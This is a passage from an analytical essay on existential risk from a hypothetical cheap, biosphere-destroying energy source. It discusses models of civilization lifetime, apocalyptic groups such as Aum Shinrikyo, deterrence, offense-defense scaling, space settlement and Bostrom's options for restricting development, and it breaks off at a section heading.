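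### Sotos's model

The physician John Sotos applied the same arithmetic to whole civilizations in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (2018). He wanted to estimate how long a civilization can go on sending signals between the stars. His *E* is the number of "entities", such as people, groups or governments, that control a means of ending civilization. His *P* is the yearly probability that each one triggers it, for any reason, including hatred, mental illness, stupidity and bad design. The chance that civilization survives for *y* years is

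*C*(*y*) = (1 − *P*)^(*Ey*)

Pharmacologists call the dose that kills half of a test group the median lethal dose. Sotos borrows the idea for the time by which half of all civilizations with a given *E* and *P* have fallen silent. It is approximately

0.7 ÷ (*E* × *P*) years

The average lifetime is always less than 1 ÷ (*E* × *P*).

These results rest on the strong assumptions that *E* and *P* stay constant, that every entity has the same *P*, and that entities act independently. They also assume that the weapon never fails and that its first use ends civilization. Sotos counts only entities that can deliver a weapon as well as make or obtain one, so he puts *E* at about 2 for the Earth today (the leaders of the United States and Russia). For civilization to have at least an even chance of lasting 1,000 years, *P* could then be at most 0.00035.

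Sotos expects biotechnology to raise *E*. To estimate how far, he searched PubMed, a database of medical research, for papers on genetic techniques published from 2008 to 2015. The papers listed more than 1.5 million different author names, almost 180,000 of which appeared on at least five papers. If all of those frequent authors could end civilization and *P* were one in ten million, half of such civilizations would be gone in about 39 years. Sotos himself considers an *E* of 10,000 with the same *P*, which gives a 1 per cent chance of disaster within ten years.

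Sotos also imagines hospitals around the world employing a million people to engineer viruses for individual patients. If each of them could end civilization, *P* would have to be below one in a billion to limit the risk to 1 per cent over ten years. He thinks this may be impossible, given human nature.

His count of authors measures how many people have the skills, and he says that far fewer actually engineer organisms. More importantly, no known technique would let any of them end civilization. His forecast of a median lifetime of decades to centuries therefore assumes that such a technique will arrive and spread, but whether it will is much of what the thought experiment leaves open.

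Sotos compares his model with one that Joshua Cooper published in 2013. Cooper assumed that each of ten billion people had a one in ten million chance per year of releasing an agent that kills about half the population, and found that humanity would last 8,000 years on average before falling below 4,000 people. Those figures imply about 1,000 attacks in the first year, so for most of the 8,000 years humanity would be a small remnant with few attackers. An energy source that destroyed the biosphere at its first use would leave no such remnant.

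### The silence of the sky

Sotos then uses his model to explain why astronomers have found no sign of other civilizations among roughly 10²⁴ stars in the visible universe. The economist Robin Hanson calls whatever prevents civilizations from arising or lasting the Great Filter. In Sotos's model, a filter that lets through only one in 10²⁴ doesn't need an extraordinary cause. Half of the remaining civilizations stop communicating in each median lifetime, and halving a number 80 times divides it by about 10²⁴. If *E* is a million and *P* is one in a billion, the median lifetime is about 700 years, and only one civilization in 10²⁴ is still communicating after 56,000 years.

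Sotos argues that this could happen everywhere because any intelligent species produced by evolution would have inherited diseases and want to cure them. It would therefore develop biotechnology, probably before settling other planets, and the knowledge needed to cure genetic disease can also be used to cause it.

The weak point is the assumption that every civilization has the same *E* and *P*. If one in a million found a way to reduce *E* × *P* to zero, about one in a million would still exist after 56,000 years, rather than one in 10²⁴. Sotos says that allowing *P* to vary would make survival less likely. This is true when *P* varies between people in one civilization, where a single person determined to act is enough, but variation between civilizations makes survival more likely, because the safest ones outlast the others. Astronomers would also see an empty sky if life or intelligence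 hardly ever arose, so an empty sky does not show how large *P* is on Earth.

### Who has wanted to destroy the world

In *Agential Risks* (2016), the philosopher Émile Torres tries to identify the people behind *P* by imagining a "doomsday button" within everyone's reach. Torres argues that fewer types of people would press it than one might suspect. Anyone who knowingly causes human extinction this way must be willing to die and want everyone else to die too. That excludes most governments and political terrorists, who want to change the world and need people to live in it. Even a suicide bomber usually hopes his own group will survive.

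Torres describes five kinds of agents that might deliberately cause a catastrophe on this scale: superintelligent machines, people with private grievances, ecoterrorists, religious terrorists and rogue states. Torres thinks the people with private grievances may be the most numerous, and suggests that school shooters who planned to die in their attacks would plausibly have pressed the button. Torres finds some religious groups that wanted to destroy the world and others that committed mass suicide, but no notable group that combined the two.

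In *Maniacs, Misanthropes, and Omnicidal Terrorists*, Torres (2023) separates what such people want to do from why they want to do it. The possible aims are to kill a large part of humanity, destroy civilization, set off a worldwide war, or cause human extinction. The distinction matters here because an energy source that destroys the biosphere would defeat many of these people's purposes. Someone who wants to save other species from humanity would have no use for it, and neither would a believer who expects a chosen few to inherit the Earth, though both might use a weaker weapon. So *p* falls as the destruction becomes more complete, provided the users understand what the source will do.

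*Existential Terrorism* (Kallenborn and Ackerman, 2023) identifies three ideologies that might lead a group to seek the end of humanity or civilization. The first holds that a corrupt world must perish to make way for a better one, and the second that nature can flourish only without people or civilization. The third is an extreme form of the view that morality should aim to minimise suffering. In 1958 the philosopher R. N. Smart objected that this view seemed to recommend a "benevolent world-exploder". Kallenborn and Ackerman know of no violent group that has adopted the view as its programme.

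With about eight billion people alive, some writers consider it almost certain that at least a handful will want to exterminate humanity. They are reassured that this would currently be much harder for one person than for a group, whose members usually have to share a motive that few ideologies can supply. They conclude that terrorists are extremely unlikely to destroy humanity in the near to medium term, because terrorists' ambitions have always far exceeded their capabilities. The thought experiment removes both protections by assuming that the energy source is easy to use and that very few people are needed.

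Stated beliefs are a poor guide to *p*. The forum post *The map of agents which may create x-risks* lists the Voluntary Human Extinction Movement among those willing to end the world but lacking the technology, though Torres notes that the movement rejects violence and coercion. The Finnish writer Pentti Linkola said he would press a button and sacrifice himself if it meant that millions of people would die, but saying so in print takes much less commitment than spending years on a weapon. The model depends on how many people who talk this way would act if acting became easy, which nobody knows.

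### Aum Shinrikyo

The best-documented group that tried to hasten an apocalypse is the religious movement Aum Shinrikyo. It began in Tokyo in 1984 as a yoga and meditation group with fifteen followers. According to the World Religions and Spirituality Project's *Aum Shinrikyō Timeline*, its founder, Asahara Shōkō, at first taught that the group could save the world from catastrophe if enough people reached enlightenment. He still expressed this hope in August 1988.

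That autumn, a follower died during ascetic training and the leaders covered up the death. A few months later, members killed another follower who planned to reveal it. In November 1989 they murdered a lawyer who was investigating the movement, along with his wife and infant son. Asahara justified these killings with a doctrine called *poa*, which held that a spiritual master could help the spirits of the dead towards a better rebirth. In February 1990 Aum ran candidates for parliament, who lost badly and were ridiculed by the press. By April, Asahara was teaching that the world could no longer be saved as a whole and that only mass destruction would purify it.

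Aum had far more people and money than most violent groups. Philipp Bleek, a specialist in weapons proliferation, reports that it had about 10,000 members in Japan by 1995 and spent millions of dollars on unconventional weapons. His *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* describes how members bought land in Australia where they hoped to find uranium for nuclear weapons, and searched the papers of the inventor Nikola Tesla for a machine that could cause earthquakes. They also made and released what they believed were biological weapons several times between 1990 and 1993, apparently without harming anyone. Asahara concluded that the Americans had exaggerated the danger of bioterrorism to trick groups like his into wasting their time.

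Aum's members killed seven people with the nerve agent sarin in the city of Matsumoto in 1994. In March 1995 they released sarin on the Tokyo subway, killing thirteen and injuring thousands. According to the World Religions and Spirituality Project, the subway attack was probably meant to cause chaos and prevent a police raid. Nielsen quotes the historian Charles Townshend as saying that the police found enough sarin to kill more than four million people. The gap between that figure and the death toll shows how hard it was for Aum to turn a dangerous substance into an effective weapon.

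Much of what researchers know about Aum's biological programme comes from interviews and correspondence with the group's former leaders, some of them on death row. *Aum Shinrikyo* (Yuki, Hough and colleagues, 2011) draws on this material. Bleek, who worked on the early stages of that study, finds it both reassuring and worrying. The head of the programme had studied virology but had little practical experience with bacteria, and Bleek thinks that if the group had overcome the obstacle that probably stopped it, the next one would probably have stopped it instead. But many of its failures came from bungling that a more careful group might avoid, and its members kept trying after they failed.

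Aum is good evidence that a rich group with educated members can try to bring about mass death. It is much weaker evidence that such groups would fail if the energy source were easy to use, because they would not face the obstacles that Aum did. Aum's members also expected to survive the apocalypse, so they would have had reason to want easy nuclear weapons, but not a device that destroyed the whole biosphere.

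There seems to be no reliable count of serious attempts to end the world, but an invented one shows how a historical record would enter the formula. Suppose historians found ten attempts in the past fifty years, or one every five years, in a world averaging six billion people. If a million people could have succeeded, and they were as likely to try as anyone else, the risk of the world ending would have been about 0.3 per cent a century. If everyone could have succeeded, the world would have had an even chance of lasting three and a half years. The true rate could be higher than such a record suggests, because people who believe they cannot succeed may never try.

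### The careless, the mistaken and those who make threats

Many people would use a cheap, powerful energy source to heat homes, make steel and pump water, and they could far outnumber those who would ever misuse it on purpose. If a billion households each had a source that could destroy the biosphere by accident, keeping the total risk to 1 per cent a century would require an accident rate of at most one per ten trillion household-years. Manufacturers could not test a device to that standard, because even a trial of a million devices for a hundred years would cover only 100 million device-years.

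Torres argues that many more people could cause a catastrophe by accident than would want to cause one, and notes that even tightly regulated laboratories make mistakes. One American government laboratory accidentally contaminated a relatively harmless flu sample with a dangerous strain of bird flu. Sotos himself caught the flu in a late-1970s pandemic that he attributes to a virus preserved in a laboratory.

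Other users might cause a disaster while trying to do good. Suppose several research groups each discover how to switch on a new energy source, and each has to judge whether it is safe. If any one of them goes ahead, everyone bears the consequences, so the decision depends on the most optimistic group rather than the average one. Bostrom and his Oxford colleagues Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg named this problem the unilateralist's curse.

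Suppose the experiment is a bad idea, and each group has a 16 per cent chance of wrongly concluding that it is worth doing. If five groups judge independently, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 58 per cent. With ten groups it is more than 80 per cent, even if none of them is malicious or unusually careless.

A group can reduce the problem by treating other groups' restraint as evidence. If nine equally competent groups have considered an experiment and decided against it, a tenth that favors going ahead should suspect that it has made an error. This works only if the groups know about one another, and they may not if each keeps its work secret for fear of spreading it. The problem is also smaller when all the groups rely on the same data and methods, because they then tend to make the same errors.

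Someone could also build the source to make demands. Destroying the biosphere would kill the extortionist too, so the victims would know that a selfish one had no reason to carry out the threat. To be believed, he might act unstable, or rig the device to go off unless he regularly resets it. Either would make the threat more convincing by increasing the chance that the device is used, whether or not he wants it to be. If a thousand people a year made such threats and only one threat in 10,000 ended in disaster, the risk would be nearly 10 per cent a year. Giving in to some threats would encourage others, while refusing every demand would risk disaster whenever a threat was not a bluff.

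Governments would face the same temptation. A state that would never want to destroy the world might still want a weapon that could, to deter its enemies. Much of the risk would therefore remain even if *N* excluded everyone who wanted to destroy the world.

### Where the model may mislead

One objection to this arithmetic is that the same person may seldom have both intent and competence. Nielsen observes that people who seek the apocalypse often have serious mental illness and are usually not very competent. If skilled people are a thousand times less likely than others to want mass death, *p* for them is a thousand times lower than a survey of the whole population would suggest.

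There is little evidence for such a large difference. Aum recruited many educated people in their twenties and thirties, some with real scientific expertise, and one of its killers was a qualified doctor. Torres cites research describing the largest group of members of the Earth Liberation Front, a radical environmental movement, as well-educated men who were comfortable with technology. These examples show that skilled people can have bad intentions, but not that education makes people more dangerous, because researchers are more likely to study groups that had some success. Philippe van Nedervelde, a Belgian reserve officer interviewed for Gizmodo's *Yes, One Person Could Actually Destroy the World*, worries less about terrorist organisations than about clever individuals with a violent grudge against humanity. His worry fits the thought experiment better than the present, because the easier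 a source is to use, the less the need for skill protects people.

The assumption that attempts are independent is also doubtful. Aum made many attempts under a single leader, so counting each as a separate decision would exaggerate how often the intention arises. If attempts average one a year and are independent, about 63 per cent of years include at least one. If they instead come in bursts of ten, about once a decade, fewer than 10 per cent of years do. Since the first success would end everything, this bunching reduces the yearly risk. Imitation raises the risk when an attempt fails or a threat succeeds, because publicity can give other people the idea.

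There is also no reason for *p* to stay the same. Asahara's teaching shifted in less than two years from saving the world to purifying it by mass destruction, after a series of crimes and a public humiliation. Torres expects climate change and species loss to produce more apocalyptic movements and ecoterrorism. This is plausible, since such movements tend to grow in times of crisis, but nobody has shown how many of the extra members would turn to mass murder.

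Changes in the annual risk affect the long-term result more than almost anything else in the model. A constant risk of 1 per cent a year eventually destroys every civilization. If the risk starts at 1 per cent but falls by a twentieth each year, about 82 per cent of civilizations survive indefinitely, because future risks add up to a limited total. Sotos calculates that if *E* rises by 1 per cent a year, a median lifetime of 600 years falls to about 190. A civilization can therefore last if *p* keeps falling faster than the number of able people rises.

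The model also leaves out the chance that somebody notices. A would-be destroyer has to learn the method, buy what it requires and assemble it, and each step might attract attention. If there are *s* steps and each carries an independent chance *d* of detection followed by arrest, the share of attempts that get through is

(1 − *d*)ˢ

If attempts have a 20 per cent chance of being stopped at each of ten steps, about 11 per cent get through. Aum gave the Japanese authorities several chances to stop it. In the autumn of 1990 the police arrested three of its leaders over a fraudulent land purchase, and the group dismantled its weapons facilities because it feared a raid, but it later started again. In 1993 neighbours complained about a foul smell from one of its buildings, and the police collected samples, but nobody tested them until after the subway attack. Bleek concludes that the group was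 emboldened because it faced no consequences for earlier crimes, and that a firmer response to those crimes might make worse ones less likely.

An easy source would offer fewer chances to detect an attempt. If using it took only two steps, with the same 20 per cent chance of detection at each, 64 per cent of attempts would get through. If one person a year on average would otherwise succeed, detection would lower the yearly chance of catastrophe from 63 per cent to about 47 per cent.

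## Why defense after discovery may fail

Suppose anyone can learn to build the energy source, and a few people each year try to destroy the biosphere with it. Society could threaten them with punishment, stop each attempt, contain the damage after someone triggers the source, or settle people beyond its reach. The first three already protect people from other dangers, but they would work much less well against a source that acts instantly and everywhere on Earth, because it would leave no time to respond.

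### Deterrence

A threat deters people if the punishment they expect outweighs what they hope to gain. If *V* is the value someone puts on an attack, *q* the chance of being punished for it and *L* the loss that the punishment would cause them, deterrence requires

*qL* > *V*

Between nuclear-armed states, *q* and *L* are both high. A government can usually tell who launched a missile, and the leaders who ordered the launch have cities to lose. The Soviet Union raised *q* further with its Dead Hand system, which, according to Nielsen, ensured that its missiles would be used even if its leaders were dead.

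For people who accept death, *L* is close to zero. In Aeon's *None of our technologies has managed to destroy humanity yet*, Bostrom and a co-author list hatred, nihilism, revenge, extortion and delusion among the motives of the apocalyptic residual. The threat of prison might stop an extortionist, who hopes to live and spend the money, but it would do little to deter a nihilist who expects to die in the attack.

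The chance of punishment falls when nobody can identify the attacker, which is likely if the parts are cheap and often bought for other reasons. *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) mentions a more hopeful suggestion about cyberattacks, that the effort needed to stay anonymous and to trace an attacker may change with scale in a way that eventually favors defenders. That could help against a long campaign of small attacks. But if a single use destroys the biosphere, nobody survives to trace the user, so courts could punish only people whose attempts failed.

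Using the source would also kill the user, so anyone who understands it and fears death already has a reason not to use it. The people who go ahead are therefore mostly those whom threats do not deter. Punishment might still deter some who fear being caught before they succeed. But if threats stopped 99 per cent of the 1,000 people who would otherwise try each year, ten would still try.

### Stopping every attempt

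If each attempt has an independent probability *f* of getting past the defences, the chance of stopping all of *n* attempts is

(1 − *f*)ⁿ

A defence that stops 99 per cent of attempts, which would be excellent in ordinary policing, has only about a 37 per cent chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) of stopping 100 attempts in a row. With ten attempts a year, the world would more likely than not be destroyed within seven years. To have a 99 per cent chance of surviving 100 attempts, defenders would have to hold *f* to about one in 10,000.

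Several safeguards in a row can reach that level. If four independent safeguards each miss one attempt in ten, together they miss one in 10,000. But real safeguards often share weaknesses, such as a corrupt official who can switch off two of them. Showing with 95 per cent confidence that *f* was below one in 10,000 would also take about 30,000 realistic tests without a failure.

The calculation is too pessimistic if failures are not independent. Suppose the defence has a 1 per cent chance of having a flaw that every attacker can exploit, and otherwise stops everyone. The failure rate still averages 1 per cent, as before, but the chance of surviving 100 attempts is 99 per cent. Defenders with a clean record might not know whether their defence had such a flaw, and attackers who kept trying new methods would make one more likely.

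People usually make dangerous technologies safer by learning from accidents. After several Comets, the first commercial jet airliners, broke up in flight in the 1950s, their maker strengthened the cabins. Nielsen reports that airline deaths per passenger have fallen by a factor of roughly 50 over the last 50 years. Defenders against the energy source could learn from attempts they had stopped, but not from one that succeeded in destroying the biosphere.

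### What a working defence would need

One objection to Sotos's model of how long civilizations last is that somebody would invent a defence against any technology that threatened a civilization for thousands of years. His replies mostly concern biology, but they are also relevant to the energy source.

He points out that there may be many different attacks, each needing its own defence. People who attack computer systems already collect flaws that the defenders have not found, so that they can use another when one is repaired. If living things were open to a million different attacks, and each defence took a year to develop, civilization could be at risk for a million years even though every defence eventually worked. Similarly, people might learn to block one way to ignite the deuterium in seawater and then discover another, or discover that someone can release a different store of energy.

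The million-year figure assumes that no defence covers more than one attack, which is often untrue. Clean air protects people from many airborne germs, and a firebreak can stop a fire whatever started it. Sotos also cites a computer science theorem that no program can stop every possible piece of self-replicating software. Joshua Cooper had already applied the theorem to biology, but Sotos leaves open whether it strictly applies to living things. Even if it does, it implies only that no single defence is perfect, and a particular attack might still be easy to stop.

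A defence must also be deployed after it is invented. Unless most people have been vaccinated beforehand, health authorities facing an engineered disease have to detect it, identify the agent, and develop, test, manufacture, distribute and administer a remedy, perhaps in billions of doses, before the disease takes hold. If each of those seven steps had a 95 per cent chance of succeeding in time, the sequence would succeed about 70 per cent of the time. An energy source that acted at once would leave no time for any of these steps, so the defence would have to be in place worldwide before the first attempt.

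People might not want a defense that also takes away something they need. Sotos imagines hospitals that treat cancer with engineered viruses. If those viruses were contagious, he expects that people would refuse a vaccine against them, because it would rule out cancer treatment later. People might also resist a device that disabled the energy source, since it would cut off heat and power to everyone nearby.

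A defence must also be activated in time, and an attacker can target the people or machines that trigger it. Sotos considers letting people decide when to activate their own protection, but thinks this would require a government to trust its population more than any government yet has. If a disaster took only seconds, the response would have to be automatic. Automatic activation is acceptable for a sprinkler, which does little harm when it goes off by mistake, but not for a defence that shuts down a continent's power.

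Finally, a defence may be impossible in principle. Every known organism adjusts the activity of its genes to its environment. If an attack exploited this ability, and the only way to stop it was to remove the ability, the defence would presumably kill the organism. Similarly, if the energy source were a reaction that ran in any liquid water, people could prevent it only by getting rid of the water.

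Sotos offers these points as illustrations and calls them speculative. They give good reason to doubt that a defence will arrive automatically, but they do not show that any particular attack is unstoppable.

### When no defence would work

Defense is hardest against what Nielsen calls dominant recipes for ruin, such as a cheap and easy way to make a black hole. No known material blocks gravity, no known process could take a large black hole apart, and anything thrown into it would make it bigger. Nielsen concludes that the only protection would probably be to suppress the branches of science and technology that lead to the recipe.

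A defence such as a missile shield can remove much of the threat from other dangerous inventions if it is developed before them. A dominant recipe is dangerous even if defensive research comes first, so speeding up that research does not solve the problem.

Nielsen thinks a more plausible example is some form of grey goo, a hypothetical swarm of tiny machines that copy themselves using surrounding material. He thinks it might be easy to create and hard to stop except by preventing its development, and says that something like it has happened at least twice, at the origin of life and in the Great Oxidation. These events are little evidence about whether defence can work, because no one was trying to stop them.

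Defenders would find it hard to establish that a recipe was dominant, because they would have to show that no technology could stop it, including technologies nobody has thought of. In practice, they might know only that they had searched for a defence and not found one. They would then have to decide how much freedom to give up in case none existed.

### How the balance changes with investment

The offense-defense balance compares the cost of attacking successfully with the cost of preventing or surviving the attack. Garfinkel and Dafoe ask how this balance changes when both sides invest more. Their simplest example is a country building a wall along its border. A wall along half the border is almost useless because the enemy can walk around it, so doubling its length much more than doubles its value.

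Their model of software flaws makes the pattern exact. A system contains *N* flaws. The attacker and the defender each find some of them at random, and the attacker can use only those the defender has missed. If both sides put in enough effort to find *x* flaws each, the attacker can expect to have

*x*(*N* − *x*) ÷ *N*

usable flaws. With ten flaws in the system, this is 0.9 when each side finds one, 2.5 when each finds five, and zero when each finds all ten. Greater investment helps the attacker up to the halfway point and helps the defender after it. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this offensive-then-defensive scaling, and their model of ground invasions behaves in much the same way.

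They give four conditions that together are enough to produce the pattern. A defender who fully covers a point can stop any attack there. With enough investment, the defender can fully cover every point. With less investment, at least one point remains exposed. An attack that fails at every point fails as a whole, but one that succeeds at any point does real damage.

Missile defence probably breaks the second condition. In the model Garfinkel and Dafoe use, an attacker fires *A* missiles at a ship, which fires *D* interceptors. Each interceptor has a probability *P* of destroying its target, and each missile that survives has a probability *Q* of hitting the ship. The expected number of hits is

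*Q* × *A* × (1 − *P*)^(*D*/*A*)

Suppose that a ship fires two interceptors at each incoming missile, that each interceptor has a 90 per cent chance of success, and that every surviving missile hits the ship. One missile in 100 gets through. If both sides fire ten times as much, the share stays the same, but the ship takes ten times as many hits. The defender could in theory fire enough interceptors to stop every missile, but the interceptors would get in one another's way and might hit friendly forces. Garfinkel and Dafoe therefore expect more missiles on both sides to keep favoring the attacker.

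They leave terrorism and attacks with pathogens to future work, so applying their conditions to the energy source is an extrapolation. If someone could trigger the source anywhere, defenders would have to protect the Earth's whole surface, about 510 million square kilometres. If the world spent $300 billion a year on this, roughly what Americans spend on fire safety, that would come to less than $600 per square kilometre. Nielsen's teenager with $10,000 could outspend the local defences about 17 to one. Spending 100 times as much on defence would reverse that advantage, but it would take about a quarter of the world's economic output.

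This comparison is crude, since few people could reach most of the open ocean and defenders would concentrate on places where an attack was likely. They would do better still if they could control a rare ingredient, as governments do with bomb-grade uranium and plutonium. But the first condition matters more than the budget, because if guards standing next to the device could not stop the reaction once it began, covering every point on Earth would help only if they arrived before someone triggered it.

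Defending against the energy source would therefore probably resemble missile defense, in that more investment on both sides would favor the attacker. But unlike a ship, which can often survive a hit, the biosphere could not survive one successful use. The defenders' best hope is that they would be far richer than the attackers. In missile defense, firing four interceptors at each missile instead of two reduces the share that gets through from one in 100 to one in 10,000, if the interceptors fail independently.

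### The case for defence

In *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (Clancy, 2024), the innovation economist Matt Clancy gives reasons to expect defenders to keep an advantage as technology advances. He argues that new technologies usually start out expensive and unreliable, so large organisations get them first. The atomic bomb project, for example, employed about one in every 1,000 American workers at its peak. Most people do not want to cause mass death, so groups that do will tend to be small. Defenders can also recruit and raise money openly, while attackers have to look for skilled people in secret.

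Clancy turns this into a simple model. Technological capabilities grow at a rate *g* each year, and small groups get each one *T* years after large organisations do. If a share *s* of capabilities is defensive and a share *o* is offensive, and only small groups attack, then the ratio of defensive to offensive capabilities in use is

*s*(1 + *g*)^*T* ÷ *o*

Suppose discoveries are as likely to help attackers as defenders. If capabilities grow by 5 per cent a year and attackers lag 20 years behind, defenders would have about 2.7 capabilities for every one available to attackers. Faster growth raises this ratio, so Clancy concludes that permanently faster science would make people safer on balance.

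He also considers artificial intelligence that gives small groups early access to a fraction *x* of the capabilities they would otherwise have to wait for. The ratio becomes

*s* ÷ (*o* × [*x* + (1 − *x*) ÷ (1 + *g*)^*T*])

Clancy's appendix prints a 1 in place of the first *x* in the brackets, apparently by mistake. If *x* is one half, the defenders' advantage in the example falls from 2.7 to about 1.5, and if *x* is 1, it disappears.

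There is some evidence that large institutions respond quickly to a crisis. In 2020, about one in every 20 to 25 new scientific papers concerned Covid-19, and in Clancy's view mRNA vaccines did the most to limit deaths. He also analysed a forecasting tournament on existential risks. Answers from the subject experts imply that the annual risk of an engineered pandemic killing more than 1 per cent of people will peak at about 0.4 per cent between 2030 and 2050, then fall to about 0.13 per cent. Skilled general forecasters expected much lower risks and a much smaller fall. Clancy notes that nobody knows how much of the expected fall reflects better defences.

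Tournament participants also thought humanity was much more likely to face an engineered pandemic it would survive than one that would wipe it out. A survivable attack could serve as a warning and attract money and researchers, but the first use of this energy source could not.

The lag could still be valuable. If the source began as a costly government project and took 20 years to become cheap, defenders would have 20 years to prepare. But if the first version was already cheap, *T* would be zero and defenders would lose that advantage. The model also counts capabilities without accounting for whether they match, and even many defensive inventions would be useless if none of them could stop the source.

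Fire safety is better evidence that a rich society can live with an easy means of destruction. It cost the United States nearly $1,000 per person in 2014. Most of the protection this money bought was in place before any particular fire began, and it worked even though many people dislike fire codes and starting a fire is far easier than defending against one.

Nielsen thinks people might one day secure buildings against disease in a similar way. He credits Carl Shulman with the observation that space in a high-containment laboratory costs only a few times as much as ordinary property in San Francisco. Nielsen suggests that severe enough biological disasters might make it worth protecting all buildings, though he isn't proposing that everyone live in a laboratory.

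But fire gives defenders advantages that the energy source might not. It usually starts small, people can see or smell it, and walls and roads slow its spread. The oceans, by contrast, are connected, so a reaction spreading through them at ten kilometres per second would reach the far side of the world in just over half an hour. If the source needed some rare material, people might be able to remove it from their surroundings, as builders do with flammable cladding, but they could not remove all the deuterium from the sea.

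David Deutsch makes the most general argument that defence is possible. He holds that anything the laws of nature permit is achievable with the right knowledge. If no law forbids protection against the source, people lack it only because they do not yet know how to make it. This is a strong reply to the claim that no defence can exist because none is known. It is also a reason to continue research, because a society that stops learning will not discover the protection it needs.

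Deutsch's principle does not guarantee a defense against a source that acts immediately and everywhere, for two reasons. First, the laws of nature may not permit a defense against a dominant recipe, and the principle does not settle whether they do. Second, the principle does not limit how long it could take to develop a defense. A shield that people could build after 200 years of research would be achievable in Deutsch's sense, but useless if someone used the source next year. The principle applies equally to the source, which people could also build with the right knowledge.

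### Spreading into space

If people cannot defend the Earth, some could live on other planets so that one attack would not wipe out humanity. Sotos recommends treating each inhabited planet as a separate civilization, with its own number of potential attackers and its own chance that each one acts.

Suppose each settled planet has a 1 per cent risk of destruction a year. A single planet would last 100 years on average. If there were ten and they failed independently, the chance of losing all of them within a century would be only about 1 per cent. But if no more were settled, the last would survive for just under 300 years on average, so ten planets would sustain civilization only about three times as long as one.

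Continued settlement improves the odds of survival. If each surviving planet founds a new colony every 50 years on average, colonies appear twice as fast as they are lost. Starting with ten planets, the chance that all of them and their descendants eventually die out is (1/2)¹⁰, or about one in 1,000. Sotos accepts that colonisation at an increasing rate might overcome short lifespans, and would therefore expect to find the longest-lived civilizations where habitable planets are close together. Settlement would not save the Earth's biosphere, only the settlers and whatever species they had taken with them.

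The colonies would have to survive without supplies from Earth, and they might be established too late. Interstellar travel is much harder than the biotechnology that worries Sotos, so he expects the danger to arrive first. A cheap energy source might shorten the wait by making space travel easier, but people would still have to survive on Earth while they built the first colonies.

Colonists would also probably take the knowledge of the source with them. Sotos notes that people might behave differently after watching another planet destroy itself, though this could inspire imitators as well as caution. If someone radioed instructions for a new and easier trigger to every colony, the colonies' risks would no longer be independent. And a source powerful enough to wreck a planet might also power a ship to the next one, so an attacker on one world could reach them all.

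How far people would have to go to escape depends on how the disaster spreads. A reaction confined to the Earth's oceans would not harm a self-sufficient colony on Mars. Vacuum decay, which travels at the speed of light, would eventually reach everyone except people already so far away that the expansion of the universe kept them out of its range.

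## Preventing anyone from using it

If nothing can contain the energy source after someone sets it off, safety depends on preventing anyone from setting it off. Bostrom considers four ways to protect a civilization from a black ball: restrict technological development, change people's motives, create extremely effective preventive policing, and create effective global governance. He thinks the first two have limited promise. The other two would end the semi-anarchic default condition, his name for today's limited policing and global governance.

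### Restricting technological development

Halting technological development would stop the energy source only if researchers everywhere never discovered it. Bostrom uses "technology" to cover scientific ideas and ways of organising people as well as machines, so a complete halt would mean ending nearly all inventive activity. He considers this unrealistic, and thinks that if it did succeed, the permanent stagnation would itself be an existential catastrophe.

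Giving up a few dangerous lines of research is more practical. Bostrom's example is laser isotope separation, a way of enriching uranium. Any method that produced bomb material with less energy or in smaller plants would weaken an important barrier to nuclear weapons, and he doubts that slightly cheaper nuclear power could make up for that.

A narrow ban works only if people know which research leads to the danger. In the mid-1930s, Szilard suspected that beryllium could sustain a chain reaction, so a ban based on his best guess might have covered the wrong element. Researchers might likewise not know what to avoid until one of them had found the energy source.

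Governments could try to keep the discovery secret, but they have little practice at suppressing science. A 1951 American law lets defence agencies block a patent and order the inventor to keep the invention secret, but it does not bind inventors who never apply for a patent. In the 1970s and 1980s, several American agencies tried and failed to stop the publication of strong encryption methods. Attempts to hold back some bird flu research may have drawn more attention to it. Bostrom admits that this record may make secrecy look less effective than it is, because a successful attempt might leave no public trace.

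### Guarding a scarce ingredient

Governments have controlled materials more successfully than ideas. The best precedent is fissile material, the plutonium and highly enriched uranium that nuclear bombs need. Ted Taylor, a leading American bomb designer, told the writer John McPhee that one way to make a bomb was so simple that he did not want to describe it. According to Nielsen, the published remarks prompted at least two people to work out plausible designs of their own. They lacked fissile material, which Nielsen says the nuclear states still control "somewhat well".

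This is good evidence that a society can survive the spread of dangerous knowledge if it guards something needed to use that knowledge. Fissile material is unusually easy to guard because making it takes a large industrial effort and households have no use for it. Even with these controls, nine states have nuclear weapons.

The precedent would not apply to a source made from common materials. If the fuel were deuterium, for instance, inspectors would have to monitor everyone's drinking water, because a glass of tap water contains about eight milligrams of it. Bostrom makes the same point about the glass, metal and batteries in easy nukes. Controls on materials fail when the economy needs the materials in too many places, or when everyone already owns them by the time someone discovers the dangerous use.

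Controls might still work if the fuel were common but the trigger needed something rare. Governments could also try to create a bottleneck. Bostrom suggests having a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order instead of letting anyone buy a DNA synthesis machine. Similarly, the energy source might run only in guarded power stations that sent electricity to everyone else. But this would protect people only as long as nobody could build the source at home, and the thought experiment assumes that a small group can.

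### Changing motives

Education, psychiatric care and efforts to draw people out of violent movements would have to reduce the number of willing users to zero if a single user can destroy the biosphere. Bostrom doubts that anything short of re-engineering human nature worldwide could come close to achieving this.

He also estimates that halving the apocalyptic residual would reduce the risk from easy means of mass destruction by perhaps 5 or 10 per cent. The figure is low because nobody knows how destructive a new weapon would be. It might let an average person kill a million people, ten million, or everyone, and Bostrom treats each tenfold step as about equally likely. The number of attackers needed to devastate civilization is therefore uncertain by several factors of ten. Halving the number of attackers covers only a small part of that range:

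log₁₀ 2 ≈ 0.3 of a tenfold step

Halving the residual changes the outcome in about 5 per cent of cases if the uncertainty spans six such steps, and in about 10 per cent if it spans three.

One use of the energy source would be enough to destroy the biosphere, so changing people's motives helps most if willing users are already extremely rare. If ten people a year would otherwise succeed, the world would last about five weeks on average, and halving their number would extend that to about ten weeks. If only one person every thousand years would succeed, halving that rate would add another thousand years on average.

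Screening people can also help while few have the necessary skills. A new technique might need specialised equipment for its first few years, and employers could screen the people who worked with it. American institutions that handle dangerous pathogens already have to assess staff who will have access to them. Bostrom argues that a person with bad intentions can look for a country with laxer rules, and that the checks focus on samples of microbes although information is becoming the greater danger. Screening would give time for other measures to be put in place, but it would stop working once ordinary people could use the energy source.

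### Preventive policing

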